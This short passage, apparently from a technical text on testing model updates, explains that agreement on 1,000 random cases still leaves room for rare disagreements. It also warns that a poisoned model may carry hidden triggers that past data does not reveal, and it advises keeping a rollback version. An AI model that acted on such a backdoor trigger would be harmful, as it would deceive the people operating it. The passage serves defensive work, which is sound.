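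Comparing two versions of a model can miss rare changes. If they agree in 1,000 randomly chosen situations, they could still disagree in up to about 0.3% of similar ones, at the 95% confidence level. For an agent that makes a decision every five minutes, that could mean almost one different decision a day. Past situations are also unlikely to include the false readings that an attacker has trained a poisoned model to respond to, so it makes sense to keep the previous version ready to restore.
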